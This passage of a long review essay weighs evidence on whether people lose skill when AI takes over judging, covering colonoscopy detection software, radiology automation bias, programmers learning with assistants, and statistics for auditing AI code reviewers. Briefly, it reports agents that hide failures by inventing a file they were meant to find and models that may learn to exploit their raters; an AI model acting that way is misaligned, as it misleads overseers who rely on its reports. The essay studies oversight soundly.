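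In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that when software reliably spots growths, doctors may shift time and skill from scanning each frame to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what a growth is. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities needed when the software fails or misleads. Such a shift could well happen, but the Polish figures show no benefit from it. Better exposure of the bowel should have helped doctors find more adenomas on the days when the software was on, but they found fewer than before it was introduced.

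Budzyń and his co-authors described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for clinical studies to establish whether the effect is real. They also said that performance fell after AI was withdrawn, which is slightly misleading because the centres had kept the software and the doctors were still using it on other days.

### Studies in Japan and Norway found no lasting decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers classed doctors as high detectors if they had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived, and as low detectors otherwise. They matched 2,356 patients examined with the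 software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, then plotted a cumulative sum, a running total that rises or falls after each examination according to whether the result beats an expected rate. The slope of the line therefore changes when performance does.

In the rooms without software, the high detectors kept up a higher detection rate and their learning curves steepened, while the low detectors' curves did not change significantly. Neither group declined, whereas in Poland the centres with the best records had fallen furthest. The Japanese high detectors' performance is more impressive because the researchers chose them for their good earlier results, so regression to the mean should have pulled them down.

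The main weakness of the Japanese study, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, is its length. Over three years, doctors may improve with practice whatever tools they use, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the software. All the doctors used the software some of the time, so the researchers could not compare them with doctors who never had.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, agreed that the Japanese results suggest skill loss may be less of a problem, but they raised another concern. In the rooms without software, doctors had detected more adenomas of 10 mm or larger and had detected invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. Henry and East suggested that the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths, which would mean that doctors working unaided were better at finding the growths that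 matter most.

Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers in rooms without software and 16 in rooms with it. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, large enough that doctors should rarely need help to see them, so the team thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in ways the matching had missed. The team also reported no significant difference in overall detection of advanced growths (4.7% without software, 4.1% with it).

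The disputed cancer rates may also be misleading. The reply gives them as 1.8% and 0.7%, but 31 cancers among 2,356 patients is only 1.3%. The published percentages would make sense as shares of all growths found, if there were about 1,700 growths in the first group and 2,300 in the second. Software that finds many extra tiny growths would lower the share that are cancers even if the doctors missed none. Per patient, the rates are about 1.3% and 0.7%, a smaller but still not trivial difference.

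The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues comes closest to measuring doctors' unaided skill after they stop using AI software. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 doctors at three clinics each went through three phases in the same order: without the software, with it, and without it again. Each aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies per phase, and together they performed 5,013. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or larger, because Norway's national registry records this without waiting for a laboratory result.

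| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group was significantly worse after the software was removed. Three of the experienced doctors did worse than at the start and three did better. Their starting rates ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%, so the differences between doctors were far larger than any effect of the software.

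Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, and that the harm may disappear some time after a clinic removes it. The experienced Norwegian doctors' examinations after removal took place, on average, about four months later than their examinations with the software. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies.

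The different measures could also explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors did not find advanced adenomas less often, so any loss there probably involved small growths. The Norwegian count excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so doctors who had started to miss only those would have looked unchanged.

### Trainees improved with the software but kept little of the gain

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors had each performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. The software helped them considerably while it was on, but had no measurable effect for their experienced colleagues. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026), a randomised trial, also found a benefit for junior doctors. Most of the extra adenomas found with the software in that trial were tiny, and doctors found about as many advanced adenomas with it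 as without it.

The Norwegian trainees kept almost none of their gain after the software was removed, once the researchers accounted for who did each examination. The adjusted odds ratio is only 1.03. The unadjusted rate was 36.3%, compared with 31.9% at the start, which suggests that they kept more than half of the gain, but a few strong performers did most of the later examinations. The three trainees with the highest starting rates performed 41% of the group's examinations in the first phase and 71% in the last, while three of the others performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations.

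The trainees were therefore no better without the software than they had been about 17 months earlier. The software may have kept them from learning, or they may have already learned most of what practice teaches, since Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies. A comparison group that trained without the software would have helped to settle this, but the trial had none.

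*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, compared the independent practice of six doctors, some of whom had trained with detection software and some without, across 6,000 patients. Those who had trained with it later had an adenoma detection rate 5.3 percentage points higher and a serrated lesion detection rate 5.4 points higher. They also spent 0.8 minutes longer inspecting the bowel, which may account for some of the difference.

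This result offers the most hope that AI can teach. But doctors vary so much that two or three naturally careful ones in the same group could produce a five-point gap. The result is also evidence about unaided skill only if those doctors later worked without the software. If they kept using it, their higher rates may just show that it was helping them.

### Radiologists follow wrong suggestions while the tool is on

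Radiology research has concentrated on how radiologists perform when they can see an AI's wrong answer. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. An AI system suggested a grade for each image, and the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy was 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the very experienced.

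Neither the 80% nor any of the lower figures measures how accurately the radiologists read on their own. Correct suggestions may have raised their accuracy above its normal level, so the difference may overstate the harm from wrong ones.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with an AI's marks and once without. On some scans, the AI marked harmless variations in the arteries. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The groups were very small, and the AI's mistakes were all false alarms, so the study didn't test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm.

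Experience protected readers in both experiments, though only partly in Dratsch's. This matters for the irreversibility argument because the experienced readers learned much of what they know by reading scans unaided. If future radiologists learn mainly with AI, they may remain as easy to mislead as today's beginners, even after many years of practice. But experienced readers may differ from beginners in other ways, and no study has yet followed a generation that trained with AI.

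Warnings do not seem to solve the problem. According to the same review, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved doctors' results overall, but they followed its errors on hard cases.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) examined why trainee radiologists revised their readings after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed a grade because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, greater trust in the AI was the main reason. Trainees can therefore become surer of a reading without looking at the image again, which may make it harder for them to notice gaps in their own skill.

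AI can also teach people a flawed ability that looks like a real one, which Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call mis-skilling in *AI as Teammate*. They cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students read misleading AI explanations. These students diagnosed less accurately than students who had no explanations, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. The experiment shows that wrong explanations mislead students while they have them. It doesn't show that the students keep making the same mistakes later, which mis-skilling would require.

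### Almost nobody has tested radiologists with the tool off

Automation bias can occur without any loss of skill, so experiments that give radiologists wrong AI suggestions don't show whether months of working with AI make them worse at reading alone. There is very little evidence on that question, and no published study appears to have measured radiologists' unaided accuracy before and after a long period of AI use. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* (2025), a case study of a Swedish hospital, describes how far deskilling may occur in radiology as still needing investigation.

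The closest evidence is a mammogram experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. This suggests that people may search less thoroughly if they think something else will catch their mistakes, which would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill.

In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight residents use chest X-rays from 150 patients with COVID-19 to score how badly the disease had damaged the lungs. The residents worked without AI, with AI available on request, and with AI built into the reading process. This design can show whether AI helps residents score more accurately and whether it is better to offer it only on request. To show that the residents had become better or worse readers, researchers would have to test them again without AI after a longer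 period of use.

Such a study would be easier in radiology than in colonoscopy. A hospital could take old scans with known outcomes and have its radiologists read the same set without AI, once before it introduces AI and again a year later. Because the cases would be identical, a change in the patients could not explain a change in the results. The hospital could also calculate hit rates, false-alarm rates and d', which the colonoscopy studies could not do. It would need enough scans that the radiologists did not remember them, and ideally a second group of radiologists who worked without AI throughout the year.

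### Size, speed and cause

The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Polish interval is a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the Norwegian interval for experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. A true fall of between two and five points would fit both, although the two teams counted different kinds of growth. The Norwegian trial makes a loss of six points or more unlikely under its conditions, but it does not show that the loss was zero.

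We also don't know how much such a loss would matter to patients. Lower detection rates are associated with more bowel cancer, but much of that evidence predates the software, and the growths in question are mostly small. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review, notes that no randomised trial has shown that detection software reduces cases of bowel cancer or deaths from it. The harm from losing about as much unaided detection as the software adds is equally uncertain.

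The speed of the Polish decline is the best reason to doubt that lack of practice caused it. The doctors performed 648 diagnostic colonoscopies without AI in the later period, only 18% fewer than before, and they were still looking at the bowel when the software was on. Doctors with decades of experience would not normally lose a fifth of their detection rate within about three months because of such a small drop in practice. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of experienced doctors are unlikely to change much over a short period, so the passing of time did not cause the decline, but this reasoning also counts against deskilling.

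The Polish researchers attribute their result to doctors who rely on AI becoming "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. This describes a lack of effort rather than a lost ability, even though their paper's title calls it deskilling. It also fits the Norwegian results, since doctors who had only grown less careful could recover within months of losing the software. If this explanation is right, the Polish study is weak evidence that the handover can't be reversed, because a hospital could take the task back without retraining anyone. The evidence would be weaker still if an unusual mix of patients affected the result.

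There is still little research on this question. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the study by Budzyń and colleagues. To find out whether the effect is real, Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which every doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. Lost skill might carry over from one period to the next, so such a trial would also need some doctors who never used the software. It would have to keep testing the others for months after they stopped using it, because carelessness should fade fairly quickly without the software, while a lost skill should return only with practice.

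## Are people losing the ability to judge code, writing and AI outputs?

Software companies can hand over more of their judging than the Polish colonoscopy centres did. An endoscopist using detection software still examines every patient, but a company using an AI code reviewer can release a change that nobody has read. How much skill programmers could lose depends partly on how often companies do this.

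### AI now does a large share of code review

GitHub, the site where many companies store and review their code, launched an AI reviewer in April 2025. It now does more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. BTW Media reports that more than 12,000 organisations have it review every proposed change automatically. Neither figure shows how often AI is the only reviewer, because a person may review the same change. Tianzhou's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* found that AI assistants write over 60% of the reviews that bots post, up from about 20% at the start of 2025, but all of that growth could have come from AI assistants replacing older automated tools.

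Amplifying, which tracks coding agents' public activity on GitHub, sampled 120 Copilot-written changes that projects accepted between 30 July and 28 August 2026. A person other than the author had reviewed 64.2% of them, though with a sample this small the true share could be anywhere from about 56% to 73%. In repositories that belonged to a company or had at least ten stars (users' marks of approval), the share was 80.5%. Projects accepted changes without a human review after a median of 12 minutes, compared with about 74 minutes for the others. Many small projects would have had no second reviewer before AI either, so not all of the changes without a human review are cases of people giving up judgment.

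A recorded review may also involve little judging. In April 2026, GitHub began giving companies separate counts of developers who engage with Copilot's code reviews and developers whose changes Copilot reviews but who don't engage with the results, according to GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users* (2026). A company could use these counts to check whether its staff are losing practice, the first step in the argument that the handover is irreversible.

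AI researchers also use AI judges on their own systems. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz writes that people who build search and question-answering systems commonly score them with a language model, and often build the same or a similar model into the systems. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are moving from human to AI ratings when they train models, because AI ratings are cheaper. People still rate samples of output to check whether the AI judge agrees with them, and write reference material such as lists of facts a good answer should contain.

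### Programmers who used AI learned less about a new tool

Reviewers cannot judge code well if they don't understand the libraries (packages of ready-made code) it relies on. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help gets in the way of learning a library. Their research came from Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant.

Shen and Tamkin paid 52 programmers $150 each to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Everyone could search the web and read the instructions. Half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone was told to work as fast as they could and had at most 35 minutes. The programmers then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

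Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, but the paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen programmer who worked without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. With 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI users were not significantly faster on average, although all of them finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

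The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill closest to reviewing, and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. They plausibly attribute the pattern to how many errors people had to fix while working. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, while the median AI user ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, such as starting an operation and never waiting for its result, so people who had to fix them learned the concepts involved.

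Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
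| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, as high as the group without AI, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. The people who relied on the AI to check and fix their work, and so handed over judging as well as producing, took the longest and learned the least. The two who let the AI write their code and then worked to understand it did best.

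These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working. Someone who was already struggling with Trio would have had more reason to ask the AI for repeated fixes, so the weak understanding behind the low scores may partly have caused that pattern rather than resulted from it. To find out, an experiment would have to assign people to the patterns.

### One hour of learning tells us little about lost skill

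Of the trial's 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, although Anthropic describes them as "mostly junior". The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so the trial is evidence that experienced programmers also learn less about a new library when AI helps them. This matters because the code they review keeps changing.

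Participants in the Trio study had no skill in the library to lose, so the study bears much more on failing to gain a skill (never-skilling) than on losing one (deskilling). The quiz came straight after the tasks, and the AI users might have caught up in their first week of real work with Trio. Participants also had little reason to learn the library, since they earned a flat fee whatever they scored. An employee who will have to maintain the code has a better reason to ask the AI for explanations.

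The trial also had no group who could ask a colleague for help. A colleague who supplies the answer might hold back learning as much as an AI does, in which case part of the effect would not be specific to AI.

The trial may also understate the problem because its assistant was a chat window that only responded to questions. Shen and Tamkin expect that agents that write and run code by themselves would leave people with even less to think about, which is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it.

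Developers' own accounts are more mixed. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described taking on work that had been beyond them. They also described learning new skills with AI. The survey asked about gains, specifically what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, and people are poor judges of how much they have learned. Still, AI can widen the range of code a person works with, and so give practice in one area while removing it in another.

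### Evidence about writing is weaker still

For writing, researchers have mainly measured effort and memory, and seldom the ability to tell a good text from a bad one. Margondai and colleagues describe a survey of 319 office workers, covering 936 uses of generative AI, in which people who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about its output. They also report that in a brain-activity study, which Mitchell and colleagues also cite, 83% of people who wrote an essay with a language model could not accurately quote from it minutes later. Those people may not have read their essays closely, but they may still be able to judge the quality of an essay.

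Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's work on tasks such as drafting a performance review, but the improvement disappeared when they did the next task alone. If people write as well alone as they did before using AI, they haven't lost any skill, and the result shows only that they didn't learn from the AI, although it is sometimes taken as a sign of dependence.

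### Future judges learn from work that AI now does

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that automation cuts off the supply of people who can check AI's work. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Experts become experts by doing years of routine work, so a firm that automates the routine work also removes the training of its future verifiers. In simplified notation, their equation for how the stock of human expertise S changes over time is:

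change in S = δ × E^γ × (W + σP)^(1−γ) − d × S

E is time spent in education, W is time on routine work, and P is time practising in simulations. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how realistic the simulations are, and γ measures how much of the expertise comes from theory. The number δ sets how quickly study and practice turn into expertise, and d is the rate at which expertise wears away.

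Education and practice multiply each other, so when practice reaches zero no amount of education produces any new expertise. Suppose γ is 0.3, which would suit a practical trade, and AI takes over 90% of the routine work with no simulations in its place. The stock would eventually settle at about 20% of its old level. It would take years to get there. If d were 10% a year and all new learning stopped, expertise would halve in about seven years. Simulations could fill the gap, but with σ at 0.5 each lost hour of real work would need two hours of simulated work. (Catalini and colleagues do not estimate any of these numbers.)

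The equation has no term for time spent checking work, so it assumes that people learn to judge work only by producing it. If junior engineers could also learn to review code by reviewing it and getting feedback on what they missed, a firm could automate the writing of code and still train reviewers. This would not work if an AI judge did the reviewing too, so the model is most convincing for firms that automate both writing and reviewing.

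Catalini and colleagues also argue that juniors learn from experts which details matter and which they can ignore. In 12 of the 13 reports in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior developers, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, because the AI answered. They still asked them about business rules, project conventions and the overall design. Those are arguably the conversations that teach judgment, so juniors may have lost the less valuable ones. But most of them said that they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error.

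Senior staff face a different problem in the model, the "Codifier's Curse". Whenever an expert corrects an AI's output, the correction becomes training data that helps automate similar corrections. In the model, a human check costs the wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the work was good, divided by the checker's expertise. Halving expertise doubles the cost, which gives firms another reason to switch to AI checking, even though an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work.

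### Fewer young people are entering exposed jobs, for disputed reasons

Catalini and colleagues say that their mechanism is consistent with a fall in entry-level hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have the most detailed figures, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used records from the US payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while in the other three groups it rose by about 10%. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

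Employment of young people fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them. In occupations where people use it mainly to support their own work, employment was flat or rising.

Critics have offered several other explanations. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups only narrowed from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, however, roughly halved the gap to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates, education and remote work together left a gap of 8.0 points, which could be due to chance.

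This doesn't settle the matter, because AI may be especially good at the work graduates do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. But something else may also have hurt young graduates. Employment in exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

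Even if AI caused all of it, the effect on the supply of judges would be moderate so far. A profession that took in about a fifth fewer young people every year would eventually have about a fifth fewer senior reviewers, all else being equal, which would still leave plenty of people to review and teach. The collapse that Catalini and colleagues describe requires routine human work to fall towards zero, and the decline in these data is far smaller.

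Employment figures also don't capture the problem at the made-up software company, where the five newer engineers have jobs but have never reviewed a change. A profession could keep hiring at its old rate and still fail to train people to judge its work.

### An AI judge's agreement with people goes out of date

A check that an AI agrees with human judges stays valid only for a limited time, as Dietz explains. Some organisations may rely on such a check when deciding that they can accept the loss of human judges. For example, a company might have engineers and an AI reviewer judge the same 1,000 changes, find that they nearly always agree, and stop having the engineers review changes.

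A company's check of an AI judge covers only the kind of work that existed at the time. Once developers trust a judge, they start using it inside the systems it judges, to choose among draft answers, filter training data or produce training signals. Researchers have found, using human ratings, that this often improves the systems. But the systems also drift towards whatever the judge scores highly, so the scores partly measure how much access each system had to the judge.

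Here is how this might happen in the software company, with invented numbers. In the initial check, 100 changes contain faults, and the AI reviewer catches 90. The company then lets its coding agent run the reviewer on each change and revise it before submitting it. The agent fixes the 90 faults the reviewer can detect, so the reviewer catches almost none of the 10 that are still submitted. The software has improved, because 10 faults arrive instead of 100. But the 90% catch rate no longer applies, and a manager who relied on it would think that only one of those 10 faults had got through.

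Dietz adds that an AI judge can only tell systems apart on points it has information about. When every system does well on those points, the judge can no longer identify the best one, even if people could. Dietz proposes collecting fresh human judgments on current systems in every evaluation cycle. If Dietz is right, an organisation needs people who can judge for as long as it uses the AI, not only for one final round of validation.

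Dietz argues that human judgment is a safer standard because developers cannot build it into a system as they can an AI judge. This is only partly true, since developers do train models on human ratings, and the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe could teach a model to exploit its raters. New judgments from people who did not rate the training data should still be harder to exploit than a model that every developer can run thousands of times. Dietz's position paper reports no new measurements, so how fast agreement declines is unknown. Dietz also concedes that people find it increasingly hard to write test material that a language model could not have guessed.

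### Harder cases can look like lost skill

The same example shows why reviewers' skill is hard to measure. If the AI removes the easy faults, a human reviewer sees only the difficult ones and will catch a smaller share of them, even if their skill hasn't declined. Mitchell and colleagues list reasons, besides its volume, why AI output is hard to judge. An agent's explanations may not reflect what drove its actions, and some agents hide failures, for example by inventing a file they were supposed to find. Readers also tend to take fluent prose or citations as a sign of accuracy.

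A reviewer who once caught half of all faults and now catches a quarter could have changed in several ways. These are illustrative figures, calculated with the formula for the sensitivity index d':

| Situation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 5% | 1.645 |
| The reviewer lost skill | 26% | 5% | 1.0 |
| The faults became subtler | 26% | 5% | 1.0 |
| The reviewer became more trusting | 25% | 1% | 1.645 |

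Measuring false alarms helps identify reviewers who have become more trusting. They flag less of everything but can still tell good work from bad as well as before, so they need to apply a stricter standard but don't need retraining. A drop in the index can mean either that a reviewer has lost skill or that the faults have become harder to spot, because the index depends on both the reviewer and the cases.

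An organisation could tell whether its reviewers have lost skill or their work has become harder by retesting them, without AI, on old cases with known faults, as a hospital could do with old scans. If they do as well as ever on the old cases but badly on new ones, the work has become harder. If they also do worse on the old cases, they have probably lost skill. Old code can be a poorer test than old scans, because reviewers may no longer use the tools it involves. Comparing them with a group that never stopped reviewing would help to show how much of a decline comes from no longer using those tools.

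Whether the handover can be reversed depends partly on whether people have lost the skill of judging or the work has become too hard for anyone to judge. People who have lost the skill can practise, and a firm can hire others who kept it. In the second case, neither would help much, and the organisation couldn't take judging back even if its staff had reviewed code by hand throughout.

### What a long-term study would need

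Shen and Tamkin's trial tested people once, after about an hour, and the surveys relied on self-reports. Margondai and colleagues found only industry usage data and self-reports on skill loss in software engineering. Shen and Tamkin call for studies that follow real workers over months or years.

Such a study could use the same retest, starting before a company hands its code review to an AI judge and continuing for a year or two. A large company could choose at random which teams switch first, so the others provide a fair comparison. The researchers would compare newcomers with earlier hires at the same length of service. They would need about 64 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and nearly 180 in each to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

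They would also have to make sure that people working unaided did not use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. After explicit warnings, about 25% still did in the next pilot, and the researchers moved to another recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens.

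## Can people audit an AI judge they could not replace?

Contrary to the irreversibility argument, people who have lost the skill of judging may still be able to check an AI judge, because auditing is in some ways easier than judging. Suppose the software company's engineers are out of practice, and its AI reviewer handles about 120 changes a week. To take reviewing back, the engineers would have to judge all 120, at about ten minutes each. An auditor can pick 20, spend a day on a difficult one, run extra tests and ask a second AI for its opinion. If the audit covers changes from six months ago, customers will already have run into some of the faults. The manager also only needs the audit to show how often the AI reviewer errs, and an auditor who makes mistakes can still supply that figure if the manager knows the auditor's own error rate.

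These advantages have limits. Outcomes arrive late, and they mostly concern work the AI approved, since a change it wrongly rejects never goes live and so can't be shown to work. Some security faults surface only when someone exploits them. A spare day is also much less useful to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

People who check human experts also rely on signs of trouble, such as hesitation or faulty logic. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI systems lack these signs, so their users may come to think them infallible. One of his conditions for reconsidering an AI's verdict is that a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees. Audits also depend on disagreement, and we can calculate how good the second opinion has to be.

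### How an auditor's mistakes blur the result

Suppose every verdict is either "pass" or "fail", the auditor is wrong in a share h of cases, and the AI judge is wrong in a share j. If their errors are independent, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = h(1 − j) + j(1 − h) = h + j − 2hj

Now suppose the AI judge's error rate rises from 1% to 3%. The company compares a sample of verdicts from before the change with one from after it, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the disagreement rate rises from p₁ to p₂, each sample needs about 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² cases.

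| Auditor's error rate | Disagreement when the AI errs 1% of the time | Disagreement when the AI errs 3% of the time | Cases needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 3% | about 770 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 3.94% | about 1,200 |
| 10% | 10.8% | 12.4% | about 6,300 |

The weaker auditor needs five times as many cases as the stronger one, mainly because the auditor's own mistakes cause about ten disagreements per hundred cases. That noise makes the rise in disagreement harder to detect, even though the rise shrinks only from 1.96 to 1.6 percentage points. The software company makes 1,200 changes in ten weeks and 6,300 in a year. The weaker auditor would have to read every change for a year before the AI got worse and for a year afterwards, instead of auditing a sample.

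The auditor's and the AI judge's error rates are also interchangeable in the formula. If the AI judge's error rate stays at 1% and the auditor's rises from 1% to 3%, disagreement rises from 1.98% to 3.94%, just as it would if the AI judge had got worse instead. A company whose staff are losing skill could conclude that its AI judge is failing.

Estimating the AI judge's error rate is harder than noticing a change in it. Rearranging the formula gives j = (disagreement − h) / (1 − 2h), so 10.8% disagreement with an auditor whose error rate is 10% implies an AI error rate of 1%. If the company wrongly believes that the auditor's error rate is 8%, the same disagreement implies an AI error rate of 3.3%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that a company which treats human verdicts as the truth measures only how well the AI agrees with its staff. The paper's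 correction works if the company knows the human error rates and if the human and AI errors are independent. To learn those rates, the company has to test its auditors on cases with known answers, such as seeded errors.

### Investigating only the disagreements

An audit needs fewer cases if someone investigates each disagreement until it is clear who was wrong. The company can then count only the disagreements in which the AI was wrong, which make up a share j(1 − h) of all cases. With the auditor who errs 10% of the time, that share rises from 0.9% to 2.7%, and the company needs about 850 cases in each sample instead of 6,300. With the 1% auditor, it needs about 770.

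The auditor's skill now hardly affects the sample size, but it does affect how many disagreements need investigating. The weaker auditor produces about 200 across the two samples and the stronger one about 45. If each takes a day to settle, 200 would keep one engineer busy for most of a year. The company used to spread reviewing over twelve engineers and now needs only one who can still settle difficult cases, which is a good reason to doubt that a loss of skill rules out auditing.

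The investigator has to be accurate, because most of the weaker auditor's disagreements with the AI are false alarms. An investigator who settled 10% of them wrongly would blame the AI for many errors it did not make. The AI's error rate would appear to be 1.8% when it is really 1%, and 3.4% when it is really 3%. The company could still see that the AI had got worse, but it would have a poor estimate of its error rate.

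### When the auditor and the AI make the same mistakes

The arithmetic so far assumes that the auditor's errors are independent of the AI's. If both are wrong on a share c of cases, disagreement is h + j − 2c, and the earlier formula is the special case in which c equals hj. Suppose the auditor errs 10% of the time and the AI's error rate rises from 1% to 3%, but the auditor also makes all the new errors. Then c rises from 0.1% to 2.1%, and disagreement falls from 10.8% to 8.8%. The AI's error rate has tripled, but the lower disagreement makes it look more accurate. Investigating the disagreements would not reveal the new errors, because the auditor and the AI agree on those cases.

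An auditor and an AI judge are likely to share errors. Subtle faults are hard for anyone to see, and engineers who learned what a good change looks like from the AI's verdicts will tend to miss what it misses. Gan and Gan point out that a reviewer and a second AI model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material. Skill limits how many errors can be shared. If an auditor is wrong on only 1% of cases and the AI on 3%, the auditor is right on at least two-thirds of the cases the AI gets wrong.

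A second AI is the cheapest auditor, but it is likely to share errors with the first. Statisticians have therefore developed methods that use AI verdicts to supplement human ones rather than replace them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a design in which AI rates every case and experts rate a carefully chosen subsample. The organisation can then see how far the AI ratings can stand in for expert ratings on the remaining cases. The better the AI ratings predict the experts', the fewer expert ratings the organisation needs.

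*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested such a method on AI judges with serious faults. In one test, the judges' errors were strongly correlated (0.82, up from about 0.16), and in another, all the judges failed on the same 8% of cases. The estimates stayed valid in both tests because their validity depends on random checks by people, not the judges' accuracy. Poor judges only make the method less efficient. But the method treats human verdicts as correct, so it does not protect against errors that people share with the AI.

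An organisation also has to repeat the human checks. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studied AI judges that score successive versions of an AI agent. Correcting a new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version made comparisons worse on every dataset. Both this paper and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommend checking a fresh random sample instead.

### Rare faults are easy to miss

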